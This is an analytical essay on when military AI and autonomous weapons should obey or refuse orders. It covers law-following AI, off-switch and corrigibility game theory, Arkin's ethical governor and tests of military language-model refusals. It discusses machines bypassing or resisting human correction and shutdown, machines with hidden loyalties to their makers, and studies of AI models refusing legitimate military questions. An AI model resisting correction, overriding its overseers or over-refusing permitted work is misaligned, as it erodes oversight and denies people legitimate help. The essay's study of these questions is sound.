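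On 16 March 1968, American soldiers killed several hundred unarmed villagers at My Lai, in South Vietnam. Some men in the company refused to take part. Robert Maples, a machine-gunner, would not fire when Lt. William Calley ordered him to shoot people in a ditch, and other soldiers shot them.

Warrant Officer Hugh Thompson, who was flying a small scout helicopter overhead, saw American soldiers advancing on villagers hiding in a bunker and landed between the two groups. He told his two crewmen to fire on the Americans if they fired on the villagers, and he persuaded other helicopter pilots to land and fly the villagers out. His report of the killing led the commander of the operation to call a halt. A court martial later convicted Calley of murder and rejected his defence that he had been following orders.

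Thompson intervened without authority by threatening to kill soldiers on his own side. People often cite him as the model of a soldier who refuses an unlawful order, but nobody had ordered him to shoot anyone. Maples did refuse an order to shoot, but it was Thompson's intervention that saved lives.

Thompson is an awkward example for anyone who wants machines that can refuse. Giving a weapon the power to refuse an order, as Maples did, seems fairly safe. Giving it the power that Thompson used would mean building a drone that is allowed to fire on its own army when it concludes that the army is committing a crime. Thompson was right about what he saw, but a drone that wrongly reached the same conclusion would kill innocent soldiers.

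A refusal like Maples's might achieve more if it came from a machine, though. Maples saved nobody because Calley had other soldiers. If the same software controls every drone in a fleet and will not fire on people in a ditch, an officer like Calley cannot get another drone to do it. But every drone would also make the same mistakes.

### Machines that put the law first

Whether robots have to follow orders depends on how people design them, though Human Rights Watch assumed they would have to. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should be loyal to the people they work for only within the bounds of the law, and should refuse to break it for them. They call agents without this limit "AI henchmen" and think a government staffed largely by henchmen would be much more prone to tyranny.

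They want the restraint built into the design because punishment afterwards is unreliable. Legal immunities often protect officials and the state from lawsuits over their actions. The second premise of the obedience argument is that others can hold a human responsible. That premise is therefore weakest for people who work for a government, as those who command armed drones usually do.

The proposal depends on AI systems being able to work from laws as written. Legal scholars used to imagine that programmers would have to translate each law into code, and one of them, Ashley Deeks, expected that encoding every applicable rule of armed conflict would make legal safeguards in autonomous weapons hard to engineer. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that AI systems can already read laws and reason about them "with some reliability". They expect future agents to find the relevant law, keep up with changes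 to it and consult a lawyer in hard cases.

This removes only part of the difficulty. There is no time to consult a lawyer when a weapon is closing on a truck, and knowing the rule on proportionality perfectly does not reveal who is in the truck. O'Keefe and colleagues have in mind agents that do the work an expert can do at a computer, not weapons. But that work includes planning strikes and sending orders to drones, and an agent doing it could refuse before any aircraft took off, with far more time and information than the weapon would have.

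O'Keefe and colleagues would also impose legal duties directly on the agents. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025), a critical evaluation of the proposal, identifies its central innovation as giving machines legal duties without the full rights of a legal person. A soldier's duty to refuse is backed by the threat of prison, which, as Sparrow pointed out, does not deter a machine. The duty can therefore protect people only if the builders have made the machine law-abiding and somebody has checked. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) want governments to verify, before giving agents any power, that they will obey the law even when instructed not to. The details are still unsettled. More than forty scholars met in August 2025 to work on the idea, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026)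 summarised their discussions without trying to state a consensus.

The AI company Anthropic has already adopted something similar for its Claude language models. Its constitution, published in January 2026, describes how it wants the models to think and behave. Anthropic wants them to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic itself, concentrate power illegitimately, "just as a human soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters". The reasoning resembles that of Human Rights Watch. People who seized power in the past needed many others to cooperate, and replacing those others with AI systems removes this check unless the systems can also refuse. The soldier is only a comparison, and the constitution is not a set of rules for weapons. Anthropic notes that it covers its general-access models and that some specialised models do not fully fit it.

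### Four cases

Suppose a drone circling over a capital city takes its orders from one officer, with no crew watching the video. One day the officer orders it to destroy a truck bomb heading for a barracks. Another day he orders it to fire on unarmed protesters. The drone may be one that obeys every order or one that can refuse.

| Order | Machine | What happens | Who is at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
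| Lawful: destroy the truck bomb | Obedient | The drone attacks the truck. | The people in the truck and anyone close to it |
| Lawful: destroy the truck bomb | Able to refuse | The drone attacks if it judges the order correctly. If it refuses, the truck reaches the barracks. | The soldiers in the barracks, if the drone wrongly refuses; otherwise the same people as with an obedient drone |
| Unlawful: fire on the protesters | Obedient | The drone attacks the crowd. | The protesters, and afterwards anyone who opposes the ruler |
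| Unlawful: fire on the protesters | Able to refuse | The drone holds fire if it recognises the crime. | The protesters, if the officer deceives the drone or finds another weapon |

Governments that defend obedient machines usually have the first case in mind. Even in that case, the outcome depends on whether the officer is right about the truck, because a lawful order can still be mistaken. If the truck is carrying a family, the obedient drone kills them, while a drone that can refuse might detect the children and hold fire.

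A machine would hold fire when the law allowed it to shoot only if its designers had made it more cautious than the law requires. Human Rights Watch gives the example of a child who points a gun at a soldier. The law may allow the soldier to shoot, but he might think of his own children and try to capture the child instead. A machine that only followed the law could shoot. Heyns feared an army of machines that always meet the minimum standard but cannot exceed it. Law-following machines would therefore provide only part of the restraint that reluctant soldiers do.

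In the last case, the officer is unlikely to tell the drone that its targets are peaceful protesters, since he can describe them as armed insurgents and supply false intelligence to match. Heyns doubted, among other things, that robots could tell legal orders from illegal ones. A human pilot can be deceived in the same way, but she lives in the country and may know that there is an election on Sunday and that her cousin is in the square. A machine could have some of that background too if its owners allowed it, but an officer who planned to misuse the machine would have every reason to withhold it.

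### The cost of refusing wrongly

If a drone wrongly refuses a lawful order to strike a truck bomb headed for a barracks, the soldiers inside can die. An enemy could also learn what makes the drone refuse and exploit it, for instance by driving with a child in the front seat.

How much this matters depends on how often commanders give unlawful orders. Suppose that one order in a thousand is unlawful, and that a machine refuses 95 per cent of the unlawful orders and, by mistake, 2 per cent of the lawful ones. Out of 10,000 orders it will correctly refuse nine or ten and wrongly refuse about 200. A commander who sees roughly twenty bad refusals for every good one will want to switch the feature off. Now suppose that a tyrant takes over and half the orders become unlawful. The same machine will correctly refuse 4,750 orders and wrongly refuse 100. (The figures are only illustrative, and real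 refusal rates have to come from tests.)

The ability to refuse orders is therefore a kind of insurance. It has drawbacks every year, but it is most valuable if a government gives unlawful orders, which everyone hopes will never happen. An army that trusts its government will notice the drawbacks and see little of the benefit.

One way to reduce this drawback is to let the machine refuse only manifestly unlawful orders, the standard the law applies to soldiers. The machine would then obey in doubtful cases, including many strikes based on faulty intelligence, so this rule would protect the family in the truck less. But the tyranny objection is mainly about orders such as firing on a peaceful crowd, where there is little doubt.

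Designers could also let a human overrule a machine's mistaken refusal. This works well under a decent commander, but a tyrant would use the override every time. If the person who gave the order can also overrule the refusal, the refusal is only a warning. An override would have to require the agreement of someone the commander cannot dismiss, such as a judge or an officer in a separate chain of command, and getting that agreement is slow when a truck bomb is two minutes away. Anything that makes wrong refusals easy to correct seems to make right ones easier to ignore.

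### Who decides what the machine refuses

Somebody also has to choose what the machine will refuse to do. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that it is more legitimate to align machines with the law than with a set of values. This argument has considerable merit because legislatures make laws in public and citizens can vote legislators out, whereas software engineers are not elected.

But a ruler who controls the legislature can pass a statute that permits shooting protesters, and a machine that followed only the latest statute would shoot them. O'Keefe and colleagues want AI agents to obey core parts of constitutional and criminal law. That would stop some rulers, but others could amend the constitution first. In a coup, two people may each claim to be the lawful president, and a machine programmed with the entire constitution could still be unable to determine whose orders to follow.

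Anthropic's constitution uses a broader idea of legitimacy. The company's models are to consider whether someone is gaining power by a fair process, whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold that person to account, and whether the person is acting openly. These criteria would cover a ruler who rewrites the law. But they would also leave a private company's product to judge whether a government is legitimate, which many citizens would find hard to accept even if they agreed with the judgement.

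Either way, power passes to the people who build and train the machine. The secret loyalties that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe are the extreme case. A machine might refuse every unlawful order from its government and still obey its maker, and it would look law-abiding from the outside. Anthropic tells its models to refuse even Anthropic. That is the right rule, but the company could also train a model without it. Governments have their own reasons to object to a supplier's limits, as Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon showed.

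An army's soldiers grow up in thousands of different families, so no single person decides what all of them will refuse to do. Machines may be able to have a similar safeguard if a government buys them from several makers, publishes the rules for refusal and lets outsiders check for hidden loyalties. These measures would make it harder for one person to control the machines' judgement, though they would not improve it.

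### A veto without the power to attack

If an attack requires both a human order and the machine's agreement, the machine can block attacks but cannot start them. A machine with faulty moral judgment would be useless, and people might die in an emergency as a result, but it could not commit a massacre without a human order.

This assumes that the human takes as much care as before. A pilot who knows that the drone refuses unlawful attacks may start to treat the lack of a refusal as approval and look less closely at the screen. This automation bias could lead the pilot to order some attacks that a crew without such a machine would have called off, so the veto could cause some wrongful deaths as well as prevent others.

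The power to refuse orders can also become a power to decide who governs or what policy they follow. If an army depends on its machines, and in a constitutional crisis they refuse the president's orders but carry out the general's, they have in effect chosen the general. A machine that offered to obey only if the government changed its policy would be making policy itself. A safe veto would therefore have to be narrow. The machine would decline a particular act because of what the act is, and would not try to influence what happens next.

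Anthropic draws roughly this line. Its constitution lets a model decline to take part as a conscientious objector, and favors refusal over more drastic steps. For now, it largely rules out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without permission, which is a milder form of initiative than Thompson's threat. It also tells models not to resist correction or shutdown by the people legitimately responsible for them.

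That last instruction preserves the third premise of the obedience argument, that people can correct the machine, but it also limits the protection against tyranny. A ruler cannot retrain human soldiers overnight if they refuse to fire on a crowd, but he could retrain machines that accept correction if he controlled the people who train them or could pass himself off as legitimate. A machine that resisted his corrections would protect better against tyranny but much worse against its own mistakes, since it might resist an honest government just as firmly. The least bad arrangement is probably a machine that accepts correction but whose refusals no one person can change, so that a ruler who wanted to remove them would again need the cooperation of people who might say no.

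## Formal models of when a machine should obey

Whether a machine should accept a human's correction depends partly on how often each is wrong. Computer scientists study this question with simple mathematical games in which a human and a machine make a decision together and receive a score. Although the games are not specifically about weapons, the best known of them fits any situation in which a machine can hand a decision to a human, as Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*. A drone about to fire is one such situation.

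### The off-switch game

A machine with a fixed goal usually has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, because it cannot achieve the goal while it is off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked what would give it a reason to leave the switch alone. In their game, a robot is considering an action whose value to a human is U. The robot's purpose is to get her as much value as possible, but it does not know whether U is positive or negative. It can do one of three things:

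- act without asking, which yields U;
- switch itself off, which yields 0;
- propose the action and wait while the human either allows it or switches the robot off.

Suppose that the human knows U and never makes a mistake. She allows the action if U is positive and stops it if U is negative, so waiting yields whichever is larger, U or 0. Mathematicians write this as max(U, 0), and they write E[...] for an average over all the possibilities, weighted by how likely each one is. On average, then, waiting yields E[max(U, 0)]. A robot that does not ask can only act or not act, whatever U turns out to be, so the best it can expect is max(E[U], 0). The gain from deferring to the human is the difference:

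E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

The gain from asking is never negative, because the human allows the action when U is positive and blocks it when U is negative. It is above zero whenever U could be either positive or negative, so even a robot that is 99 per cent sure its action is good gains a little by asking.

The gain disappears if the robot is certain of U, and a robot that is certain will bypass any human who might choose wrongly. Sometimes it should, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. Deferring to the human helps only if the robot's uncertainty about U outweighs the human's mistakes.

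In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) calculate how uncertain a robot must be about U for it to defer to a human who sometimes errs. The robot's estimate of U follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The human's tendency to err is measured by β, which is close to 0 for someone who almost never errs and grows as her choices approach a coin toss. The robot does at least as well by deferring if the size of μ is no more than σ²/(2β). If μ and σ are both 10, the robot should defer as long as β is no more than 5. At that limit, the human would wrongly approve an action worth −5 about 27 per cent of the time. If the robot is twice as confident, with a σ of 5, β can be no more than 1.25, so it needs a far more reliable human, who would approve the same action less than 2 per cent of the time.

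This is good if the confidence is justified and dangerous if it isn't. Designers cannot solve the problem by making every machine extremely unsure of itself, because such a machine is of little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of usefulness grows as the machine has more actions to choose from.

Real machines may also not be uncertain about their goals in the right way. *The Veto Variable* (2026) conjectures that most will treat their goals as settled, but acknowledges a rival view that training can reward deference directly. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proved that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to keep their off switch from being pressed, or to get it pressed, even when they must give something up to do so. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes a design that does not rely on uncertainty because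 it always ranks deference above the task.

### An invented strike

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a drone is circling over a vehicle. The vehicle has a 0.7 probability of being a missile launcher and a 0.3 probability of being a bus. Destroying a launcher is worth +10, destroying a bus is worth −40, and holding fire is worth 0.

A drone that always attacked would average 7 − 12 = −5, so a machine that could not tell launchers from buses should hold fire. A perfect judge would destroy the launchers, spare the buses and average 7. A judge who errs at rate e on both kinds of vehicle would miss some launchers and hit some buses, averaging 7(1 − e) − 12e, or 7 − 19e. The main theorem of Wängberg and colleagues gives the same result for these numbers.

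| Who decides | Average value |
|---|---|
| A human who errs 10 per cent of the time | 5.1 |
| The same human, but half the links fail and the drone then holds fire | 2.55 |
| A machine that errs 20 per cent of the time | 3.2 |
| The human, with the machine deciding whenever the link fails | 4.15 |
| The human, with the machine able to veto an attack | 4.8 |

The human is the better judge in every row, but the machine still scores higher when the human's link fails half the time. The human scores higher only if the link works more than about 63 per cent of the time. The off-switch game has no penalty for asking, but if launchers drove away while the drone waited for an answer, and this lowered the score by more than 1.9 points per decision, the machine would again score higher.

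The fourth row complicates the obedience argument. The argument's first premise, that humans judge better, is true here, but letting the drone decide for itself after the link fails still has a higher average value than making it hold fire. Anyone who rejects that arrangement needs a reason other than average value.

The veto has a slightly lower average than the human alone because the machine blocks some good attacks, but it reduces wrongful strikes from 3 to 0.6 in 100 decisions if the human and the machine err independently. If destroying a bus counted as −60, the veto would raise the average. The kind of mistake a machine makes can matter more than the number of mistakes. A machine that wrongly spared 20 per cent of the launchers but never hit a bus would average 5.6, which is better than the human.

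All these results depend on the value of −40. If it were −100, the human would average 3.3 and the machine −0.4, so an army with only the machine would do better never to fire.

### When the human and the machine see different things

In the original game the human knows everything that matters. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, studied what happens when each side knows something that the other does not. In their example, a woman wants an assistant program to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs the old or the new operating system, and the assistant knows whether the deletion code was written for the old or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely:

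| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human cannot tell which code she is approving. She refuses on the old system, where the average is −1, and approves on the new one, where it is +2, so the overall average is 1. The average rises to 7/4 if the assistant runs old code without asking, since the worst it can do is −1, and asks only about new code, so that she knows any request is for new code. The best plan therefore has the assistant sometimes bypass the human, even though they want the same thing and neither has made a mistake.

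This happens because the assistant cannot tell her what it knows. Garber and colleagues prove that a machine able to pass on everything it observes loses nothing by always deferring. A drone that sends its crew all its data therefore has no such reason to act alone, though a drone with a weak data link might. But in some of their examples, giving the human more information or letting the machine communicate slightly more makes the machine defer less.

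A machine may also misunderstand the answer. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) describes an assistant deciding whether to book a hotel for its owner. It estimates that the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. The average value is 40 if it books without asking and 40.5 if it asks first, so it should stop asking if it misunderstands more than about 1.2 per cent of her answers. In the strike example, the gain from asking is much larger because the drone would otherwise have to hold fire, and asking remains worthwhile until the human is wrong 37 per cent of the time. A machine therefore has the least reason to consult a human about attacks it is already confident in, even when that confidence is misplaced.

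Agrawal and colleagues show that two machines that would each defer if they were alone may not defer when they act together. They found no such problem when the value of both acting equals the sum of their separate values, but this is often untrue of weapons, since two drones that hit the same launcher destroy at most one launcher. One officer may also have too many drones to watch. *The Oversight Game* (2025) addresses the related problem of when to use limited human oversight.

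### Inferring what the commander wants

The off-switch game models a single decision, whereas *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a robot that receives a series of orders and can take a different action from the one ordered. The human knows her own aims but sometimes gives an order that does not serve them. The robot is designed to serve her aims but has to infer them from her orders.

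A blindly obedient robot does whatever its commander orders, so it never adds a mistake of its own and never corrects one of hers. An inferring robot treats each order as evidence about her aims and takes the action that best serves its current estimate of them. Suppose the commander has cancelled every previous attack when children were in view, and then orders an attack with children in view. The obedient drone fires, while the inferring drone treats the order as a probable mistake and holds fire.

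Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible robot that infers what a human wants from her orders does at least as well on average as one that always obeys. The two do equally well only if the human never errs, in which case the inferring robot obeys every order. Otherwise, the inferring robot gradually approaches the highest possible score and eventually follows only the orders that are right. Its advantage over the obedient robot is eventually larger when the human errs often, but it takes longer to develop because bad orders are poor evidence of what she wants.

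These proofs assume that the robot knows what sort of thing the human might care about. In the simulations, the robot usually chose among ten actions, each described by ten random numbers, called "features", and the human's aims were the weights she gave to those features. A robot that was missing some of the features disobeyed too often and could score worse than a blindly obedient one. A robot with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than it would have with the correct list, but it still scored better than a blindly obedient one.

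A drone's model might lack a feature in the same way. Suppose it covers enemy vehicles, civilians and friendly troops, but not bridges. The commander orders the drone to leave a fuel truck alone because the truck is on a bridge that refugees will need tomorrow. Nothing in the model explains the order, so the drone treats the order as a mistake and attacks.

Milli and colleagues propose a way for a robot to check whether its model is missing something. The robot obeys its first ten orders, whatever they are, and tests whether its model could explain each one. If it often could not, the model is probably missing a feature, and the robot stays obedient. In simulation, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and just as well when none were. An army could similarly run the software in the background while human crews make the decisions, and compare its choices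 with theirs. But even thousands of routine missions may not reveal a missing feature that matters only in rare cases.

They conclude that robots should one day decide intelligently when to obey, but that for now designers should make them "err on the side of obedience". That is sensible advice for most machines but ambiguous for a weapon, because obeying an order to hold fire is cautious, while obeying an order to attack can't be undone. In the model, attacking against orders and refusing to attack count as the same kind of disobedience. But a designer worried about wrong models could make a drone obey every order to hold fire and request confirmation when an order to attack doesn't make sense.

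### A hundred strikes

The averages in the strike example also don't show how mistakes are distributed. Suppose a human crew makes 100 decisions, involving 70 launchers and 30 buses, and errs 10 per cent of the time, with each error independent of the others. On average it will hit three buses and miss seven launchers, for a total of 510. The chance that it hits no more than six buses is about 97 per cent.

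Now suppose that every drone runs the same software, and that the 20 per cent error rate is the chance that a fault makes the software wrong every time. The drones then have a 0.8 probability of making no mistakes and scoring +700, and a 0.2 probability of destroying all 30 buses, sparing all 70 launchers and scoring −1,200. The average is still 320, or 3.2 per decision, but the actual score can no longer be close to it.

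A machine can beat the human on average and still carry this risk. If the shared fault, which would destroy every bus, had only a 5 per cent chance of occurring, the machine would average 605, well above the human's 510. A government that cares mainly about its long-run average might accept that risk, but bus passengers might not.

The example is extreme, since real software is seldom wrong about everything. A fault would more likely affect one kind of vehicle or weather. Someone might also notice the fault early. A commander who inspected the wreckage and grounded the fleet after ten decisions would lose about 120 points instead of 1,200, and engineers could then correct the fault in every drone at once. Human errors are also never fully independent, because crews who rely on the same false intelligence report will make the same mistake. How much safer separate human judges are therefore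 depends on how independent their errors are and on whether anyone checks the results of the early strikes.

### What no program can always decide

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, make a more absolute argument against machines that make moral decisions. They imagine terrorists who tamper with the software of self-driving vehicles to cause fatal crashes. The army sends drones to land on suspicious vehicles and read their programs, with instructions to use deadly force if and only if a program is malicious.

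Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can work out, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Englert and colleagues show that a drone able to tell in every case whether a vehicle's program would ever carry out a harmful instruction could also solve Turing's problem, so no such drone can exist. This is true even though the drone has all the information that determines the answer.

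The proof is sound but has little bearing on the choice between a human and a machine. Englert and colleagues deliberately make no claim about whether a human could do better, and a soldier reading the same code could also make mistakes. They also acknowledge that the impossible cases may be rare. A machine that fails on some strange program could still have a lower error rate than a person on the programs it actually encounters. They recommend requiring manufacturers to supply a proof that a machine's software meets its specification. Turing's theorem does not rule this out, because a manufacturer can choose to write software simple enough to verify.

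### Whose score it is

In all the games described here, the human and the machine share one score. Garber and colleagues call this a key feature behind the original off-switch result. In the strike example, the commander therefore loses 40 points when a bus is destroyed, just as the rest of society does.

Suppose instead that the people on the buses are the commander's political opponents, and he counts a destroyed bus as +10. He approves every attack and scores 10 each time. The average score for society is −5, the same as if the drone attacked everything without asking. The commander is rational in the sense the theorems require, and a machine built to serve him does best by deferring to him every time.

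In this case, a machine that infers what its commander wants could be worse than one that only obeys him. It would learn from his orders that he wants the buses destroyed, and if he carelessly let one pass, it would destroy that one too.

Designers could instead give the machine society's scores, perhaps taken from the law. The off-switch result would then no longer guarantee that the machine defers to the commander, because it could learn little from his approval about whether an attack is good. It would have to rely on its own judgement of the attack or ask someone else.

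## Tests of machines that judge or refuse orders

Arkin's ethical governor is the best-known attempt to give a weapon a procedure for judging attacks itself. He and his colleagues at Georgia Tech developed it with money from the US Army Research Office.

### Arkin's ethical governor

The governor is software that sits between the part of a weapon that proposes attacks and the part that fires. It takes its name from the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, call it a "bolt-on component". It can block an attack but never proposes one, and it works like this:

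1. Programmers write the law of armed conflict and the mission's rules of engagement as logical statements. Some are prohibitions, such as a ban on attacking a target near a cultural landmark. Others are obligations, such as an instruction to engage enemy convoys.
2. During the mission, the governor turns sensor data, maps and orders into simple statements of fact, for example that the target is inside the zone where the mission allows attacks.
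3. It blocks the attack if any prohibition applies. If none does, it looks for an obligation to attack, and without one it also blocks the attack.
4. It estimates the harm to bystanders and buildings from different weapons and release points, and rules out any that would do too much harm for the importance of the target.
5. It then lets the weapon fire, or blocks the attack and tells the operator which rule was responsible.

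An operator can override a rule by marking it inactive. The governor stores the law of armed conflict separately from the rules for a particular mission, and changing the stored law requires two keys. This requirement restrains a bad commander only if he does not choose who holds the other key.

The prototype judged proportionality using an invented table. The table allowed no harm to bystanders for a target at the bottom of a five-point scale of importance, a "medium" amount for one in the middle, and a "high" amount for one at the top. A person, not the governor, rates each target's importance beforehand. A commander who rated every target at the top would remove most of the restraint without breaking any rules.

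The engineers demonstrated the governor on a simulated drone that patrolled an area with two attack zones. They set the drone's controller to attack every enemy it identified, so that the governor would have attacks to stop.

In one scenario, enemy soldiers were attending a funeral inside an attack zone. The governor blocked the attack because the software classed the cemetery as cultural property. Many people would welcome that result, but the rule protects the cemetery rather than the mourners, so it would not have covered the same soldiers on the road home.

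In another scenario, the drone found an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a block of flats to the north and a parked taxi to the south. The governor found a place to drop a 500-pound bomb that would spare both buildings but might kill anyone in the taxi. The table allowed that much harm. The prototype tried its most effective weapon first and moved to a weaker one only if the harm was unacceptable, so it did not evaluate its smaller missile. That missile was much less likely to destroy the convoy, but its assumed danger radius for civilians was 20 feet, compared with 2,000 for the bomb. A human crew might have checked whether anyone was in the taxi.

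Both scenarios began with an enemy that the software had already identified correctly, so they tested only whether a computer can apply written rules to facts it is given. Arkin and colleagues concede that reliable identification was "currently beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations", although they expect machines to eventually identify targets better than people. If the identification is too uncertain, their design lets the robot manoeuvre for a better look instead of firing. No soldiers faced the same scenarios, so the demonstrations are not evidence for Arkin's thesis that machines could behave better than soldiers. Communications of the ACM reported that it was unclear when, if ever, the Defense Department intended to use the system.

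### Robots that turn down an instruction

The governor mainly checks attacks that the weapon's own software proposes. Refusing a human's order is a slightly different task, because the machine must also consider who is giving the order and how to respond. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, programmed a small humanoid robot to accept an instruction only if it met five conditions:

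- the robot knows how to do it;
- it is physically able to do it;
- it can do it now, given its other goals;
- the speaker's role obliges the robot to obey;
- the action would not break any moral or social rule.

Most earlier robots could refuse an order only when they lacked the knowledge or ability to carry it out. The last two conditions let a robot refuse something it could easily do.

In the demonstration, a person told the robot to walk forward when it was standing at the edge of a surface. Its sonar detected no support ahead, so it declined and gave that as the reason. When the person repeated the instruction, the robot did not try to walk. It had now recorded that there was no support ahead, and one of its rules classed walking off an edge as unsafe, so it replied that the action was unsafe. The person then promised to catch it and gave the instruction again, and the robot walked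 forward.

The robot's ability to reverse a refusal is useful, since a machine that cannot accept an explanation will go on refusing after the danger has passed. But its rules did not require it to check whether the promise was true. A drone that worked the same way might refuse to bomb a school, then attack once an officer told it that the children had left.

Briggs and Scheutz called their demonstrations a proof of concept and planned more systematic tests. When Scientific American's *Getting Robots to Say No* raised the comparison with illegal military orders, Briggs credited Arkin's research with much of the public interest in robot ethics. Six years after the first paper, Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Why and how robots should say 'no'*, still described the robots' refusals as "rudimentary rejection dialogues". None of this work measured how often a robot refuses the orders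 it should refuse.

### DARPA's attempts to keep score

The *ASIMOV* programme, run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, aims to measure how ethically difficult a military mission is and how ready a machine is to carry it out. It does not build autonomous systems. DARPA (2024) announced seven research contracts that December. Keller, in *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*, reports that the programme lasts 24 months.

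In *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and colleagues adopt the programme's aim and suggest scoring each proposed use of a weapon. A score of 0 means the use is illegal, 1 means it meets the legal minimum as a military lawyer defines it, and higher numbers mean it improves on that minimum. Letters after the number would show that a weapon goes beyond the law, for instance by deliberately trying to reduce civilian deaths. The paper illustrates the method with the same convoy, hospital and taxi, but reports no results.

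*REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) reports DARPA-funded tests of a simulated quadcopter that searched for military targets, such as a mobile radar, and marked them. Diller and colleagues ran 215 versions of the mission, varying the direction of approach, how well the target was hidden, and how many civilians were nearby and how close they were. The drone was good at telling enemy people and vehicles from civilian ones, and it usually completed its mission. But it did badly at holding back from marking targets near bystanders, even in the easier versions. Diller and colleagues conclude that nobody should deploy it where civilians are likely to be present.

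The drone recognised the civilians but still marked the targets beside them, so recognising civilians and sparing them are separate abilities. A buyer who saw only the recognition scores might have thought the drone safe. But it ran a simple search-and-report program, so its failure is weak evidence about the best that machines can do.

A machine can also score higher by failing a test. For each group of abilities, a run's score is the difficulty of the easiest test that the machine passed. In a worked example, a machine that passes tests of difficulty 30, 50 and 80 scores 30. If it fails the easiest test and passes the other two, it scores 50. A separate confidence figure falls from 100 per cent to about 67 per cent, so readers need both numbers to see the failure.

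The sample table for recognising vehicles rates "ethical difficulty" by rain, fog, altitude and the number of hours from noon. These conditions make a vehicle harder to see without making it harder to know what to do about it, so a truck full of fighters and their children would count as easy on a clear day.

DARPA also treats adherence to the commander's intent as a key part of the programme. Testers would have to report this adherence separately from compliance with the law, because a commander may intend something unlawful.

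DARPA's In the Moment programme aims to measure how closely an algorithm's choices match those of a particular human decision-maker when trusted experts disagree, such as over which casualty to treat first. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) applies a similar idea to medical triage. Each scenario offers choices that reflect a high or low level of some attribute, such as risk aversion, and the model succeeds if it picks the choice that fits the level the testers requested. This could make a machine's judgement more predictable to the person relying on it. But a machine that can adopt a cautious person's attitude to risk can presumably adopt a reckless person's too, so the test still measures obedience, though to a requested attitude rather than a specific order.

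### Why refusal rates range from 0 to 98 per cent

Armed forces have begun to explore language models, the systems behind chatbots, for planning and intelligence work. These models often refuse requests that their makers consider dangerous. Two studies published in 2026 measured how often they refuse military questions, and the results look contradictory.

In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) tested 31 public models and three military ones on 221 questions that US Army veterans wrote without help from AI. Among the public models, outright refusals ranged from 25.8 per cent for DeepSeek R1 to 98.2 per cent for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. The study counted vague answers and changes of subject separately. One military model refused 96.7 per cent of the questions, almost exactly as often as the public model it was built on.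 Grok 4.1 Fast refused about 42 per cent when it answered directly and 83 per cent when it reasoned first.

In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked models 519 multiple-choice questions about American military rules, drawn from the law of war, the rules of engagement and the armed forces' ethics regulation. Accuracy ranged from 81.1 per cent to 95.4 per cent, and no model refused more than 1.7 per cent of the questions.

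Most of the gap comes from how the researchers chose the questions. The veterans were looking for realistic, common questions that a model was likely to refuse. Johns and colleagues went through their questions by hand to keep out violent content, because they did not want a sensitive safety filter to cause refusals. The form of the answer also matters. Helping someone plan something violent is different from choosing which of three sentences correctly states a rule. The models themselves are not the main explanation, since two of them took both tests:

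| | Veterans' questions | ARMOR 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 221 | 519 |
| How the researchers chose them | Realistic, common and likely to draw a refusal | Based on US military rules, with a check to keep out violence |
| Form of answer | Open | Choice of three |
| Refusals by GPT-5 Mini | 94.7 per cent | None |
| Refusals by DeepSeek R1 | 25.8 per cent | 1.3 per cent |

DeepSeek R1 refused fewer of the veterans' questions than any other public model but had the second-highest refusal rate on ARMOR 2025. Willingness to answer one kind of military question is evidently a poor predictor of willingness to answer another.

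The study treats every refusal as an error because the veterans meant their questions to be legitimate, so the 98.2 per cent figure is not a sign of conscience. A soldier who asks how a terrorist group builds its bombs may be trying to avoid them. FitzGerald and colleagues work for EdgeRunner AI, which builds military models, and they argue that such models should never refuse. The company has an obvious interest in that conclusion. Its complaint about useless refusals is fair, but a model that never refuses would not refuse criminal orders either.

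Developers can also largely remove refusals from a model, so a model's refusals protect people only while whoever controls it wants to keep them.

### Orders that a machine ought to refuse

The veterans' questions and ARMOR 2025 measure how often models refuse lawful requests, not how often they obey unlawful ones. A model that refused everything would score terribly on them but perfectly on a test made up only of unlawful orders, so neither kind of test is much use alone. A better test would pair each lawful order with an unlawful one that differs by a single fact. For example, the model could be asked to plan an attack on a barracks, and then given the same request with the building changed to a hospital full of patients. A model with good judgement would help with the first and refuse the second.

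In 2025, Mavi and colleagues gave models unlawful targeting orders and used refusals to measure how well the models follow the law. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), Drinkall considers this helpful but possibly insufficient, because many cases in war are not clearly legal or illegal. An explicitly unlawful order is also the easiest kind to refuse, and an officer can disguise an order's illegality.

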